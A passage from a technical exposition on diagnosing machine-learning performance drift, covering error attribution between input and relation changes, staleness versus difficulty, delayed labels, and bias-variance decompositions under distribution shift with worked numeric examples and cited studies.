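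These shares depend on the order of the two steps. If the relation changes first, the total error goes from 8 to 10 per cent, and the new mix then takes it to 17.5, so the relation accounts for 2 points and the inputs for 7.5. Three points move from the relation to the inputs only because both changes affected the same group, whose share grew by 30 percentage points and whose error grew by 10 (0.3 × 10 = 3). The data don't determine which cause should get these points. An even split would give 6 points to the inputs and 3.5 to the relation.

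This matters for any procedure that checks causes one after another. For credit scorecards, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains a decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the remaining gap to degradation of the model itself. Such a remainder can include joint effects, like the 3 points above, and measurement errors from the earlier steps.

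A change in how common an outcome is, known as label shift, can contribute to both parts because it usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), as the transformer example showed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, lists such changes as one of two primary causes of drift, along with shifts in patient characteristics.

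### Inputs that the old data lack

The identity needs r_old(x) at every input that occurs in the new period. If a kind of case never occurred before, nobody can measure the model's error on it under the old relation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. They define a shared distribution,

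s(x) proportional to p_old(x) × p_new(x) / [p_old(x) + p_new(x)],

and divide the rise in error into three steps. The inputs move from the old distribution to the shared one under the old relation. The relation then changes while the inputs stay at the shared distribution. Last, the inputs move from the shared distribution to the new one under the new relation.

In the two-group example, the hard group makes up about 32 per cent of the shared distribution. The three steps raise the error from 8 to 9.8, then to 12.9 and then to 17.5 per cent. The change of relation now accounts for 3.2 points, which is between the 2 and 5 points that the two simpler orders gave.

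When a model has many inputs, the frequencies p_old(x) and p_new(x) are unknown, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old records from new ones by their inputs alone. Given equal numbers of both, each old record is weighted by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new record by the estimated probability that it is old. Records that could plausibly belong to either period then count more, and the weighted average loss for each period estimates that period's error on the shared distribution.

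Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. In each case they built the shift themselves, so they knew the right answer:

- A model trained in West Virginia had 70 per cent accuracy there and 61 per cent in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation. The researchers had left out education, which differs between the two states, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent.
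- A model trained only on people aged 25 or under had 66 per cent accuracy on the general population. Most of the drop came from inputs that were rare or absent in training, and a model fitted to more data from all ages reached 73 per cent.
- When young people were merely too numerous in the training data, more of the drop came from the step between the old inputs and the shared ones. Giving the existing records different weights raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent without any new data.

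The relation between West Virginia and Maryland appeared to change because an input missing from the model had changed, as happened with mobility in the lockdown forecasts.

A further experiment used satellite images from before 2013 for training and from 2016 onwards for testing. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a network to produce features with a similar distribution in both sets. It reduced the loss from changed features, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels grew, and the method was no more accurate than ordinary training.

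An average change in error can also hide large differences between groups. Singh and colleagues use statistical tests to look for sizeable subgroups in which error rose by more than a chosen tolerance, and then for the variables that explain the rise. They moved a model of public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7 per cent on average but by 19.4 per cent in a subgroup containing half the population. Updating only that subgroup and the demographic variables gave an AUC of 74.8, against 73.0 for retraining on everything, though the confidence intervals overlap.

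In a second case, the researchers applied a model of hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits as a cause of both kinds of shift. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a significant drop in performance from changed inputs in any subgroup. Collecting new patients' data and retraining the model would have been an expensive way to work around a data error.

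### Later data that are harder for any model

Both parts of the identity describe the error of one fixed model, so they don't show whether a different model would have done better on the new data. If outcomes have become noisier, or the groups harder to tell apart, even a model trained on data from the new period will have a higher error.

A reference model trained on the new period makes it possible to check. The rise in the old model's error then splits in another way:

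rise in error = staleness + change in difficulty

staleness = old model's error on new data − reference model's error on new data

change in difficulty = reference model's error on new data − old model's error on old data.

In the two-group example, if a reference model has an error of 15 per cent on the new data, then 7 points of the 9.5-point rise in error reflect harder data, and retraining could recover only 2.5. The 5-point relation part is therefore a poor guide to how much retraining would help.

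*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) proposes a ratio based on the same idea. The ratio is the accuracy of a model trained at time t and tested at time τ, divided by the accuracy of a model trained and tested at τ, and capped at 1. Its average over several future periods is the Temporal Adaptation Score. For one model of the school portraits around 1970, accuracy was about 99 per cent within the training period and 77 per cent afterwards, but the score was close to 90 per cent. That implies an accuracy of about 86 per cent for the reference models, so roughly 13 of the 22 percentage points were lost because the later portraits were harder to classify, and 9 because the model was out of date.

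The grid from Holzinger and Colletti supports the idea that the 1970s were difficult. Their largest convolutional network, trained on all portraits up to each test year, scored 97.1 per cent on held-out portraits from 1944, 85.9 per cent on those from 1978 and 93.2 per cent on those from 2012. A lack of training data can't explain the dip, since the 1978 version had 34 more years of portraits than the 1944 version.

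The prediction task can also become easier after deployment. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) used dispatchers' notes from 2.57 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain to predict whether a patient's life was in danger. Performance peaked on the calls from 2020, regardless of which years the model had trained on. The researchers attribute this to the lockdown, which reduced varied injuries and routine emergencies and left a more uniform set of calls. Someone who tracked only a deployed model's accuracy that year might have concluded that the model was holding up well, when the calls had become easier to classify.

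The ratio has some weaknesses. Guessing would score 50/86, or 58 per cent, in the portrait example, so a score of 90 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The reference model also has to be good. If the new period has few records, a reference model trained on them will be poor, the old model will look fresh by comparison, and the cap at 1 will hide cases in which the old model is better. Difficulty also depends on the inputs, as the missing education variable showed.

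Comparing models trained by the same method in different years reduces some of these problems. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) does this for models that predict suicide risk from hospital records, comparing each older model with a "newborn" one trained in the current year. The paper's own method had a smaller average loss of AUC over two years than a method designed around the worst case (2.57 per cent against 3.47), but a larger one over eight years (7.65 per cent against 5.16).

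### What a rise in running error shows

Many systems treat a clear rise in the running, or prequential, error as a sign of drift. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is justified. The main condition is that the lowest error any available model could reach stays the same over time. If it does, and the learning method approaches that error with enough data, the old model's error rises exactly when training on new data would give a better model.

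The split into staleness and difficulty explains why. Let the old model be the best available for the old period and the reference model the best for the new one. Staleness then can't be negative, because no model beats the best. If difficulty has not changed, the whole rise is staleness. If difficulty has changed, the running error can mislead in both directions:

| | Old error | Lowest possible new error | Old model's new error | Staleness |
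|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 10% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Missed change | 10% | 4% | 10% | 6 points |

In the false alarm, error has risen by half, but retraining would not lower it. In the missed change, error has not changed, but a new model would make less than half as many mistakes. Hinder and colleagues also prove one-sided versions of the result. If the lowest possible error has not risen, a rise in the running error means that the model is stale. If the lowest possible error has not fallen, a stale model's running error must have risen.

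If a model isn't flexible enough, changed inputs alone can make it stale. Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and x₁ is always negative in the old period. A straight boundary that gives "yes" when x₂ is negative then works perfectly. If x₁ is always positive in the new period, the correct straight boundary gives "yes" when x₂ is positive, although the relation between inputs and answer hasn't changed. For yes-or-no outcomes, staleness and a changed relation do coincide if the models predict probabilities, can approximate any reasonable function and use squared error.

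The reverse can happen when only the final yes-or-no decision counts. If the probability of "yes" at some input falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the relation has changed and the error there rises from 10 to 20 per cent. But "yes" is still the best answer, so a retrained model would make the same decision.

Hinder and colleagues tested eight kinds of classifier on eleven datasets, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. They shuffled the real data to remove any existing drift, then changed the inputs, the relation between inputs and labels, or both. Changing only the inputs significantly reduced accuracy in all but two combinations, where the results were inconclusive. A rise in running error is therefore good evidence that something has changed, but it is poor evidence of a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

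### Labels that arrive late

All these comparisons need the true outcomes, which may arrive long after the predictions. A lender doesn't know whether a three-year loan will be repaid until the borrower defaults or the term ends. If outcomes take a year to arrive, this month's running error measures predictions made a year ago, and a change that happened last month won't show up for about another eleven months.

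The input part of the attribution identity uses only the old losses and the new inputs, so an analyst can estimate it as soon as the new inputs arrive, provided that the old data contain similar cases. In the two-group example, the analyst could immediately predict the rise from 8 to 12.5 per cent. The further rise to 17.5 per cent depends on r_new(x), so the analyst could not detect it until the outcomes came in.

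*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes this problem in a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The researchers tested it over six-month periods, each starting a month after the last. In the second period, precision, the share of flagged customers who left, fell sharply. Recall, the share of leavers the model flagged, hardly changed. The study's indicators of changed or missing inputs did not explain the drop.

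Precision may have fallen because fewer customers were leaving. Suppose a model flags 70 per cent of leavers and 2 per cent of everyone else. If the share of customers who leave falls from 4 to 2 per cent, recall stays at 70 per cent, but precision falls from 59 to 42 per cent. The distribution of inputs barely changes, because only 2 customers in 100 have moved from one group to the other. A monitor that tracks the inputs could easily miss the change.

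Input monitors can also raise alarms over harmless changes. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, two variables shifted but only one meaningfully affected the model's error. Three standard tests for changed inputs flagged both. Indicators of data quality have a narrower use, and they can be computed without outcomes. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical models after deployment, tracks missing inputs and data delays to detect changes in hospital workflow.

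Using whichever outcomes have arrived so far introduces bias. A loan can default at any time before its final payment date but counts as repaid only at the end, so defaults are overrepresented among early outcomes. A lender can avoid this by predicting default within the first twelve months and checking each prediction when the loan reaches twelve months. The outcomes then arrive on a fixed schedule, but the lender learns nothing about later defaults.

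## The bias-variance decomposition when test data follow another distribution

The bias-variance decomposition splits up the error of a training procedure, averaged over all the models it might have produced, whereas the comparisons so far split up the error of a single trained model. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat introduced it to machine learning in 1992 in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Textbooks usually assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, but the derivation barely depends on this assumption.

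### The derivation for squared loss

As before, the output at a fixed input x is Y = m(x) + ε, where m(x) is the expected output and ε is noise with variance σ². Training produces a predictor f_T. The subscript T stands for everything that can vary in training, namely the records in the training set and, for a neural network, its random starting parameters and the order of the examples. The average predictor f̄(x) is the mean of f_T(x) over T.

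The error on one test output then has three parts:

Y − f_T(x) = ε + b + d, where b = m(x) − f̄(x) and d = f̄(x) − f_T(x).

The noise ε varies with the test output, and d varies with the training set and run. The bias b is a fixed number, although nobody knows it. Squaring the sum and averaging over test outputs and training runs gives

E[(Y − f_T(x))²] = E[ε²] + b² + E[d²] + 2b·E[ε] + 2b·E[d] + 2E[εd].

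All three cross terms vanish, each for its own reason:

- 2b·E[ε] is zero because m(x) is the mean of Y at this input, so the noise averages to zero.
- 2b·E[d] is zero because f̄(x) is the mean of f_T(x).
- 2E[εd] is zero because the test output played no part in training. That makes ε and d independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages.

What remains is

expected error at x = σ² + b² + Var(f_T(x)),

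or noise plus squared bias plus variance. Averaging over the test inputs gives the expected error as a whole.

The term 2E[εd] is nonzero on the training points, because the model has adjusted to their noise, and it produces the optimism described earlier. Liang and colleagues keep it in their derivation for DeepBooTS to relate test error to training error. In a time series, it can also be nonzero on held-out data. If a strike begins in the last week of the training data and continues into the first test week, the noise in the two weeks is correlated, and the model's error in that test week will probably be a little below the sum of the three terms.

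### Changing the test distribution

Nothing in the derivation requires m(x) and σ² to be the values that held during training. Suppose the model learns from the old period and faces the new one, with expected output m_new(x), noise variance σ²_new(x) and new input frequencies. As long as the new noise is independent of the training data,

expected new error = E_new[σ²_new(x)] + E_new[(m_new(x) − f̄(x))²] + E_new[Var(f_T(x))].

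E_new averages over inputs from the new period, while f̄ and the variance still describe models trained on old data. A change in the expected output therefore affects only the squared bias. Covariate shift reweights the inputs in all three averages, so it raises the variance term if the new inputs fall where predictions differ between training runs.

The bias against the new relation combines two gaps. Let c = m_new(x) − m_old(x) be the change in the relation and b = m_old(x) − f̄(x) the model's original bias. Then

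(m_new(x) − f̄(x))² = (c + b)² = c² + b² + 2cb.

This cross term does not average away over training runs, because c and b are fixed numbers at a given input. It is positive if the truth moves further from the average predictor and negative if the truth moves towards it, even if the truth moves past it. Over many inputs, positive and negative values may largely cancel.

In a small example with no inputs, the procedure takes 20 outputs with mean 1 and noise variance 1, and predicts 0.9 times their sample mean. Its average prediction is 0.9, so b = 0.1. The sample mean has variance 1/20, so the prediction has variance 0.9²/20 = 0.0405.

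| Mean in the test period | c² | b² | 2cb | Squared bias | Variance | Error including noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no drift) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0405 | 1.0505 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.0405 | 1.4005 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.0405 | 1.2005 |

The mean moves equally far in both drifts, yet the errors differ by 0.2. The ordinary sample mean, without the factor of 0.9, has an error of 1.05 before the drift and 1.30 after either one. So shrinking the prediction barely changes the error without drift, but raises it by 0.10 if the mean rises and lowers it by 0.10 if the mean falls. We can't tell from the old data which way the mean will move.

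Ridge regression generalises this shrinkage by adding λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training loss. In the example, the factor 0.9 corresponds to λ = 1/9. The best λ is 0.05 without drift and 1.1 if the mean falls to 0.5. If the mean rises to 1.5, the best λ is −0.3, which enlarges the sample mean by a factor of about 1.43. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that when the relation between features and target changes, a negative λ can be optimal even with fewer features than examples, although it never is in that setting without drift. In their test on images of handwritten digits, the best λ fell from 1.03 to −0.48 as they removed the digits 4, 3 and 2 in turn from the test images.

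Authors label the pieces differently. For the drift to 1.5, Nguyen and colleagues would call the whole 0.36 bias. Patil and colleagues would call 0.01 bias and 0.10 "regression shift bias", and would group the remaining 0.25 with the noise as "irreducible error". The total is the same. "Irreducible" is fair for someone who has only old data, because no amount of old data removes c², but a few records from the new period would help a great deal. Here, bias always means the gap from the new relation.

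### Four common confusions

Variance in this decomposition is the spread of predictions from one training run to another, and people easily confuse it with the spread of the data. A model that always predicts 7 has no variance, even if the data are very noisy. If the noise variance of the outputs rises from 1 to 4 in the new period, the noise term in the example rises by 3 and the variance stays at 0.0405. Noisier data raise the variance only if the model trains on them. With a noise variance of 4 in the training period, the variance would be 0.162.

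A second confusion is over whether the training inputs are held fixed. Some researchers define bias and variance over fresh outputs at the same inputs, while others define them over entirely new training sets. Suppose the output is exactly 0 for one kind of case and exactly 2 for another, both kinds are equally common, and the model ignores the difference and predicts the mean of 20 training outputs. New training sets contain different mixtures of the two kinds, so the prediction varies around 1 with a variance of 0.05, and the squared bias is 1. If the inputs are held fixed, the outputs are fixed too, so the prediction never changes. The variance is then zero, and the whole error, 1.05 on average, counts as squared bias.

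Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) state in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* that fixed inputs give larger bias and smaller variance, but elsewhere in the paper they state the reverse. The example agrees with the first statement. Whether the inputs are fixed also affects what researchers find. When Yang and colleagues considered new training sets and made their networks wider, bias fell steadily while variance rose and then fell. Earlier theory with fixed inputs had found peaks in both.

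Even without drift, bias and variance depend on the test inputs. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* proves that for least squares, testing at new inputs from the same distribution instead of at the training inputs can't lower either bias or variance. For ridge regression with a heavy penalty, it lowers the variance.

Measured bias often includes noise. Computing the squared bias requires m(x), but a dataset usually has only one output for each input. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, therefore use the recorded labels in place of m(x), and acknowledge that this assumes the labels have no noise. Yang and colleagues define bias with the same substitution. In the shrunken-mean example, this measure of squared bias would be 1.01 before the drift and 1.36 after the mean rises to 1.5, an increase of about a third, although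 the true squared bias has grown 36-fold. It would also be 1.36 if the mean stayed at 1 and the noise variance rose to 1.35. The measure therefore can't be used to distinguish a changed relation from noisier outputs, which call for different remedies.

Bias and variance are properties of a training procedure, but a company deploys one trained model. If the 20 outputs average 1.3, the model predicts 1.17, and its squared distance from a new mean of 1.5 is 0.11. If they average 0.7, it predicts 0.63 and the squared distance is 0.76. The decomposition gives the average squared distance over all such samples, 0.36 + 0.0405 = 0.4005, and can't divide either model's error into bias and variance. The bias also isn't necessarily the error of any model the procedure could produce. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, gives the example of decision stumps (decision trees with a single split),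 because the average of many stumps is usually not a stump.

### Estimating the terms from two halves of the data

Measuring variance takes at least two models trained on independent data. One way to get them is to divide the training set at random into two halves with no records in common and train a model on each. Call their predictions f₁(x) and f₂(x). Because the two are independent and have the same mean, the expected value of (f₁ − f₂)² is twice the variance, so

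estimated variance at x = (f₁(x) − f₂(x))² / 2.

Subtracting this estimated variance from the average squared error of the two models leaves an estimate of squared bias plus noise, which equals (y − f₁(x))(y − f₂(x)). For example, if y = 1.5, f₁ = 0.8 and f₂ = 1.1, the average squared error is 0.325 and the estimated variance is 0.045, so the remainder is 0.28 = 0.7 × 0.4. The product for a single record is an unreliable estimate and can be negative, so one averages it over many test records. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) uses the same product of two independent models' errors to calculate bias on shifted inputs.

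To apply this under drift, one trains both models on old data and tests them on new data. The variance estimate uses only predictions, so it can be computed as soon as the new inputs arrive, even if the outcomes take another year. Estimating bias requires the outcomes, and separating bias from noise requires further information, such as repeated outcomes at the same input.

Yang and colleagues randomly split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half three times and trained one network of each width on each half, which gave six networks per width. Repeating the split makes the estimate more stable. When they computed the estimates separately on two parts of the data, the results differed by 0.6 per cent for bias and 3 per cent for variance.

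However, the estimates describe models trained on half the data, which usually vary more than the model people will use. In the shrunken-mean example, the variance with 10 outputs is 0.081, twice the variance with 20. If the records are dated, putting the earlier ones in one half and the later ones in the other would count drift within the training period as variance. Assigning single records at random can make the variance estimate too low, because the leakage described earlier makes the two models dependent, so it is again better to assign whole weeks.

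A cheaper method is to train several networks on the same data with different random seeds, but this captures only part of the variance. Neal and colleagues separate the total into two parts:

variance = average variance between seeds on one training set + variance between training sets of the seed-averaged prediction.

Retraining with new seeds measures only the variance between seeds. Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, prove that the missing variance is included in the bias estimate, which is on average too high by exactly as much as the variance estimate is too low. The shrunken mean is an extreme case because calculating it involves no random seed. The method would report zero variance and, without drift, an average squared bias of 0.0505, when the true squared bias is 0.01. In their main experiments, Neal and colleagues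 drew 50 bootstrap samples with replacement from one training set. These samples overlap heavily, so the average prediction of the models trained on them still depends on the original training set.

### Log loss

Many classifiers train on log loss instead of squared error. A similar decomposition holds for it, because both losses come from a family called Bregman divergences. Take a strictly convex function F, meaning one whose graph always curves upwards. The divergence of a prediction q from a target p is the height of F at p above the tangent line drawn at q:

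D(p, q) = F(p) − F(q) − F′(q)(p − q).

With F(p) = p², this is the squared error (p − q)². With F(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), it is the log loss whenever the target is an actual outcome, 0 or 1.

Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that

E[D(Y, f_T)] = E[D(Y, m)] + D(m, f*) + E[D(f*, f_T)],

where all quantities refer to one input. The terms are again noise, bias and variance, but f* is not the ordinary average of the predictions. It is the prediction at which the slope of F equals the average slope of F over the training runs. For squared error the slope is 2p, so f* is the ordinary mean. For log loss the slope is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log odds, so one averages the log odds and converts the result back to a probability. With more than two classes, Heskes shows that this means taking the geometric mean of the probabilities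 for each class and rescaling them to sum to one.

Suppose two training runs are equally likely and give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean of the odds is 3 to 1, so f* = 0.75. The ordinary mean of the two probabilities is 0.70. The table shows what happens if the true probability falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

| True probability of "yes" | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected log loss |
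|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.674 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.949 |

Variance stays the same, as it did for squared error. But nearly half of the rise in loss is noise, because an outcome with probability 0.5 is harder to predict than one with probability 0.75. For yes-or-no outcomes, a change in the relation therefore usually changes the noise as well as the bias. This also happens when the loss is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

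The bias again splits into the change of relation, the original bias and a cross term:

D(m_new, f*) = D(m_new, m_old) + D(m_old, f*) + (log odds of m_old − log odds of f*) × (m_new − m_old).

If the model's central prediction was too low, the cross term increases the loss when the true probability rises further and reduces it when the true probability falls. The cross term is zero in the table because f* was exactly right before the drift.

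Bias and variance are harder to estimate for log loss than for squared error. Yang and colleagues found no unbiased estimate of the variance. They compute f* from the same few networks whose spread around f* they are measuring, so f* is too close to those networks. As they added more random splits of the data, the estimated variance rose and the estimated bias fell, so experiments with few splits overstate bias and understate variance.

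### Why 0-1 loss has no equally clean split

The 0-1 loss is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average is the error rate. Heskes calls a decomposition "clean" if noise, bias and variance add up to the expected loss, the noise does not depend on the predictions, the variance does not depend on the labels, and the bias depends only on one central label and one central prediction.

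A single input shows why the error rate can't meet these conditions. Suppose 70 per cent of training runs predict "yes" and 30 per cent predict "no", and the label has no noise. If the label is "yes", the expected error is 0.3. Taking "yes" as the central prediction makes the bias 0, so the variance must be 0.3. If the label is "no", the expected error is 0.7 and the bias is 1, so the variance must be −0.3. The variance changes sign even though the predictions are the same in both cases. Taking "no" as the central prediction leads to the same kind of contradiction.

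Heskes proves that, among continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only when prediction and label match, only Bregman divergences have a clean decomposition, possibly after an invertible change of scale for predictions and labels. Absolute error, a common score for forecasts, therefore doesn't have one. If half the runs predict 0 and half predict 2, the mean absolute error is 1 whether the true value is 0, 1 or 2. A clean decomposition would split that error into a fixed variance and the distance between the true value and one central prediction, but that distance can't be the same for all three values.

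People have proposed many decompositions of the error rate, but each gives something up. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* criticises an earlier version for allowing negative variance and offers one that doesn't. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, finds significant shortcomings in all the earlier proposals and defines the terms for any loss function, but according to Heskes, this approach also had to relax the conditions for a clean split. Scoring a classifier's probabilities with squared error or log loss does give clean terms, though a change in either score may not match the change in accuracy.

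Drift illustrates the problem with accuracy. If the label in the example changes from "yes" to "no", the error rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7 for a typical single model and from 0 to 1 for a majority vote over many models. Disagreement between training runs therefore increases a single model's error before the change and reduces it afterwards.

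## Which term grows under drift

The decomposition shows which terms a given kind of drift can affect, but not how large the effect is, which depends on the model, the amount of training data and where the new inputs lie. Researchers have worked out the effects exactly for a few linear models and measured them for some neural networks. In many of these cases, covariate shift raises bias as well as variance, and sometimes it raises bias far more than variance.

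### A changed relation in ridge regression

Nguyen and colleagues derived both bias and variance for ridge regression. Their formulas are easiest to read when the features are uncorrelated. Let one feature have variance s in the training sample and s_new in the test period, and let its true coefficient change from β to β_new. With N training examples, noise variance σ² and penalty λ, this feature contributes

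squared bias = s_new × (β × s/(s + λ) − β_new)²

variance = (σ²/N) × s_new × s/(s + λ)².

As in the general decomposition, the new coefficient appears only in the bias. The new input variance s_new multiplies both terms.

With many features, two numbers describe how the relation changes. The coefficients form a vector β, whose length |β| is the square root of the sum of their squares. The scaling factor κ is the length of the new vector divided by the length of the old one. The alignment cos θ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. cos θ is 1 if all coefficients are multiplied by the same positive number and −1 if they are all multiplied by the same negative number.

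Suppose that all features have variance 1 in both periods. The two extremes of data are then easy to work out:

- With no data, the penalty keeps every coefficient at zero. The error beyond noise is the squared length of the new vector, κ²|β|².
- With unlimited data, the model has exactly the old coefficients. Its error is the squared distance between the two vectors, (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)|β|².

Unlimited old data are therefore better than no data only if κ cos θ is above 1/2, which means that the new coefficients are closer to the old ones than to zero.

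What happens between the extremes depends on the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues choose the λ that is best for the old distribution and let the numbers of features and examples grow together. Their formula then simplifies to

error beyond noise = |β|² × [κ² + a(1 − 2κ cos θ)],

where a is the share of the old coefficients that the average fit recovers. This share rises from 0 to 1 as data accumulate. More old data therefore always help when κ cos θ is above 1/2, always hurt when it is below, and make no difference when it equals 1/2. The amount of noise affects how quickly a rises, but not the threshold.

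The table gives the error when |β|² = 1 and the training outputs contain as much noise as signal. Drift changes the size of the coefficients but not their direction, so cos θ = 1.

| Training examples per feature | Share recovered | Variance | Error, no drift | Error, κ = 0.8 | Error, κ = 0.5 | Error, κ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
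| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

If the coefficients shrink to 0.3 of their old size, a model with unlimited old data has more than five times the error of one that always predicts zero. The variance column applies to every kind of drift in the table, but variance still contributes to the harm from training on old data. Going from no examples to one per feature raises the error in the last column from 0.09 to 0.24, entirely through variance. The bias falls slightly, to 0.07, because the average fit has recovered 0.38 of the old coefficients, which happens to be close to the new 0.3. Going from one example per feature to ten roughly halves the variance and multiplies the bias by five.

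Other kinds of change reach the threshold at different points. If the coefficient vector keeps its length but turns, more data hurt once the angle exceeds 60 degrees. If all coefficients were equally large and a share q of the features keep their effect while the rest lose theirs, κ and cos θ both equal √q. Their product is q, so more data hurt once over half the features have stopped mattering. If a share p of equally important features change sign instead, κ stays at 1 and cos θ is 1 − 2p, which falls to 1/2 when only a quarter of them have reversed.

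This analysis assumes that the penalty was chosen for the old period. With unlimited data and κ = 0.3, a penalty of λ = 7/3 would shrink the coefficients to 0.3 of their old values and leave noise as the only source of error. Someone with only old data has no reason to choose that penalty, but a modest number of new records might be enough to find it.

When features have unequal variances, the error can both rise and fall as training data increase. Nguyen and colleagues studied two groups of features that carry equal signal, one with ten times the variance of the other. The error first falls and then rises if the coefficients of the low-variance group shrink enough, and first rises and then falls if those of the high-variance group do. This matches the earlier example of features learned late, except that the amount of data varies instead of the training time.

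### Transformers and image classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the threshold matters beyond ridge regression by training small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on about a million linear regression problems with 32 features each. A transformer reads a list of input-output examples from one problem and predicts the output for a new input, without changing its parameters. In the shifted test, the examples followed one set of coefficients and the correct output for the new input followed another, so the length of the list represents the amount of old data.

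Longer lists reduced the error when the two sets of coefficients were similar and raised it when they were very different. The errors closely matched the theoretical ones, even though the formulas describe optimally tuned ridge regression with very many features, and the network had learned its own method and used 32 features.

The results were less tidy when features had unequal variances. A transformer trained on such features behaved as if it had rescaled them all to the same variance, which averages the drift over both groups. One trained only on features of equal variance showed much larger peaks in error than ridge regression does in theory. The harm done by drift therefore depended on which problems the transformer was trained on.

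The researchers also fitted a linear classifier to the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST. They divided the test images into components and shuffled the low-variance components between images. Each shuffled component kept its distribution but lost its connection with the label. When few components were left unshuffled, classifiers trained on more images had lower accuracy, as the theory suggests.

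This experiment is a less clean test of concept shift. A shuffled image combines components from different pictures and may look like nothing in the training data, so P(X) changed along with P(Y|X). The researchers also measured only accuracy, which doesn't show how much of the drop was due to bias.

### New inputs and variance

The effect of covariate shift is simplest in regression through the origin, where the model multiplies the input by a single coefficient. Suppose there are 100 training inputs with variance 1, the noise variance is 1 and the true relation is a straight line through the origin. The estimated coefficient has a variance of about 1/100, so the prediction at input x has a variance of about x²/100. The average prediction variance is 0.01 over test inputs with variance 1 and rises to 0.09 if the test inputs have variance 9.

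The relation hasn't changed and the bias is zero in both cases, so the whole increase in error comes from variance. Variance rises ninefold, but total error only goes from 1.01 to 1.09 because most of it is noise.

The effect is larger when a model has many coefficients for its data. For least squares with p features and n examples, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington show in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* that

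variance = σ² × p/(n − p − 1) × the average over features of (test variance / training variance),

if the inputs are Gaussian and the features uncorrelated. With 20 features, 100 examples and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.25 without drift. If five of the features become nine times as variable, the average ratio is 3 and the variance is 0.76. If the test inputs are less spread out than the training inputs, the ratio is below 1 and the shift reduces the error.

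The same arithmetic applies when the training inputs change instead. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) considers a method that applies what it learned from one dataset to another. Multiplying the variance of every input in the first dataset by a factor above 1 leaves the method's bias unchanged and divides the variance added by the transfer by that factor, because more widely spread inputs allow a more precise estimate of the slope.

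### Two propositions about kinds of shift

These examples suggest the simple rule that concept shift raises bias and covariate shift raises variance. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) prove two propositions that come close to this rule for neural networks. They used them to explain when averaging the weights of several networks improves predictions on shifted data.

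The proposition about bias assumes that labels have no noise and that the average predictor f̄ is almost exactly right at every input that could occur in training. The squared bias on the new data is then approximately

sum over inputs possible in both periods of p_new(x) × (m_new(x) − m_old(x))²

\+ sum over inputs possible only in the new period of p_new(x) × (m_new(x) − f̄(x))².

The sum over shared inputs measures concept shift. If the model was correct before the drift, its bias on these inputs now equals the change in the relation between inputs and targets. The sum over unseen inputs, which Ramé and colleagues call support mismatch, is the average predictor's error where it had no training data.

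The proposition about variance concerns very wide networks, which behave roughly like a method that predicts from similarities between inputs. A function K(x, x′), called a kernel, gives the similarity. If every training input has the same similarity to itself, λ_S, and almost none to the others, the variance at a new input x is approximately

K(x, x) − (1/λ_S) × the sum over training inputs xᵢ of K(x, xᵢ)².

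Suppose K(x, x) and λ_S are both 1. If the new input x has a similarity of 0.6 to one training input, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest, the variance is 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.55. If x resembles no training input, the variance is 1. The variance is higher far from the training data because no similar training inputs limit what the model can predict there.

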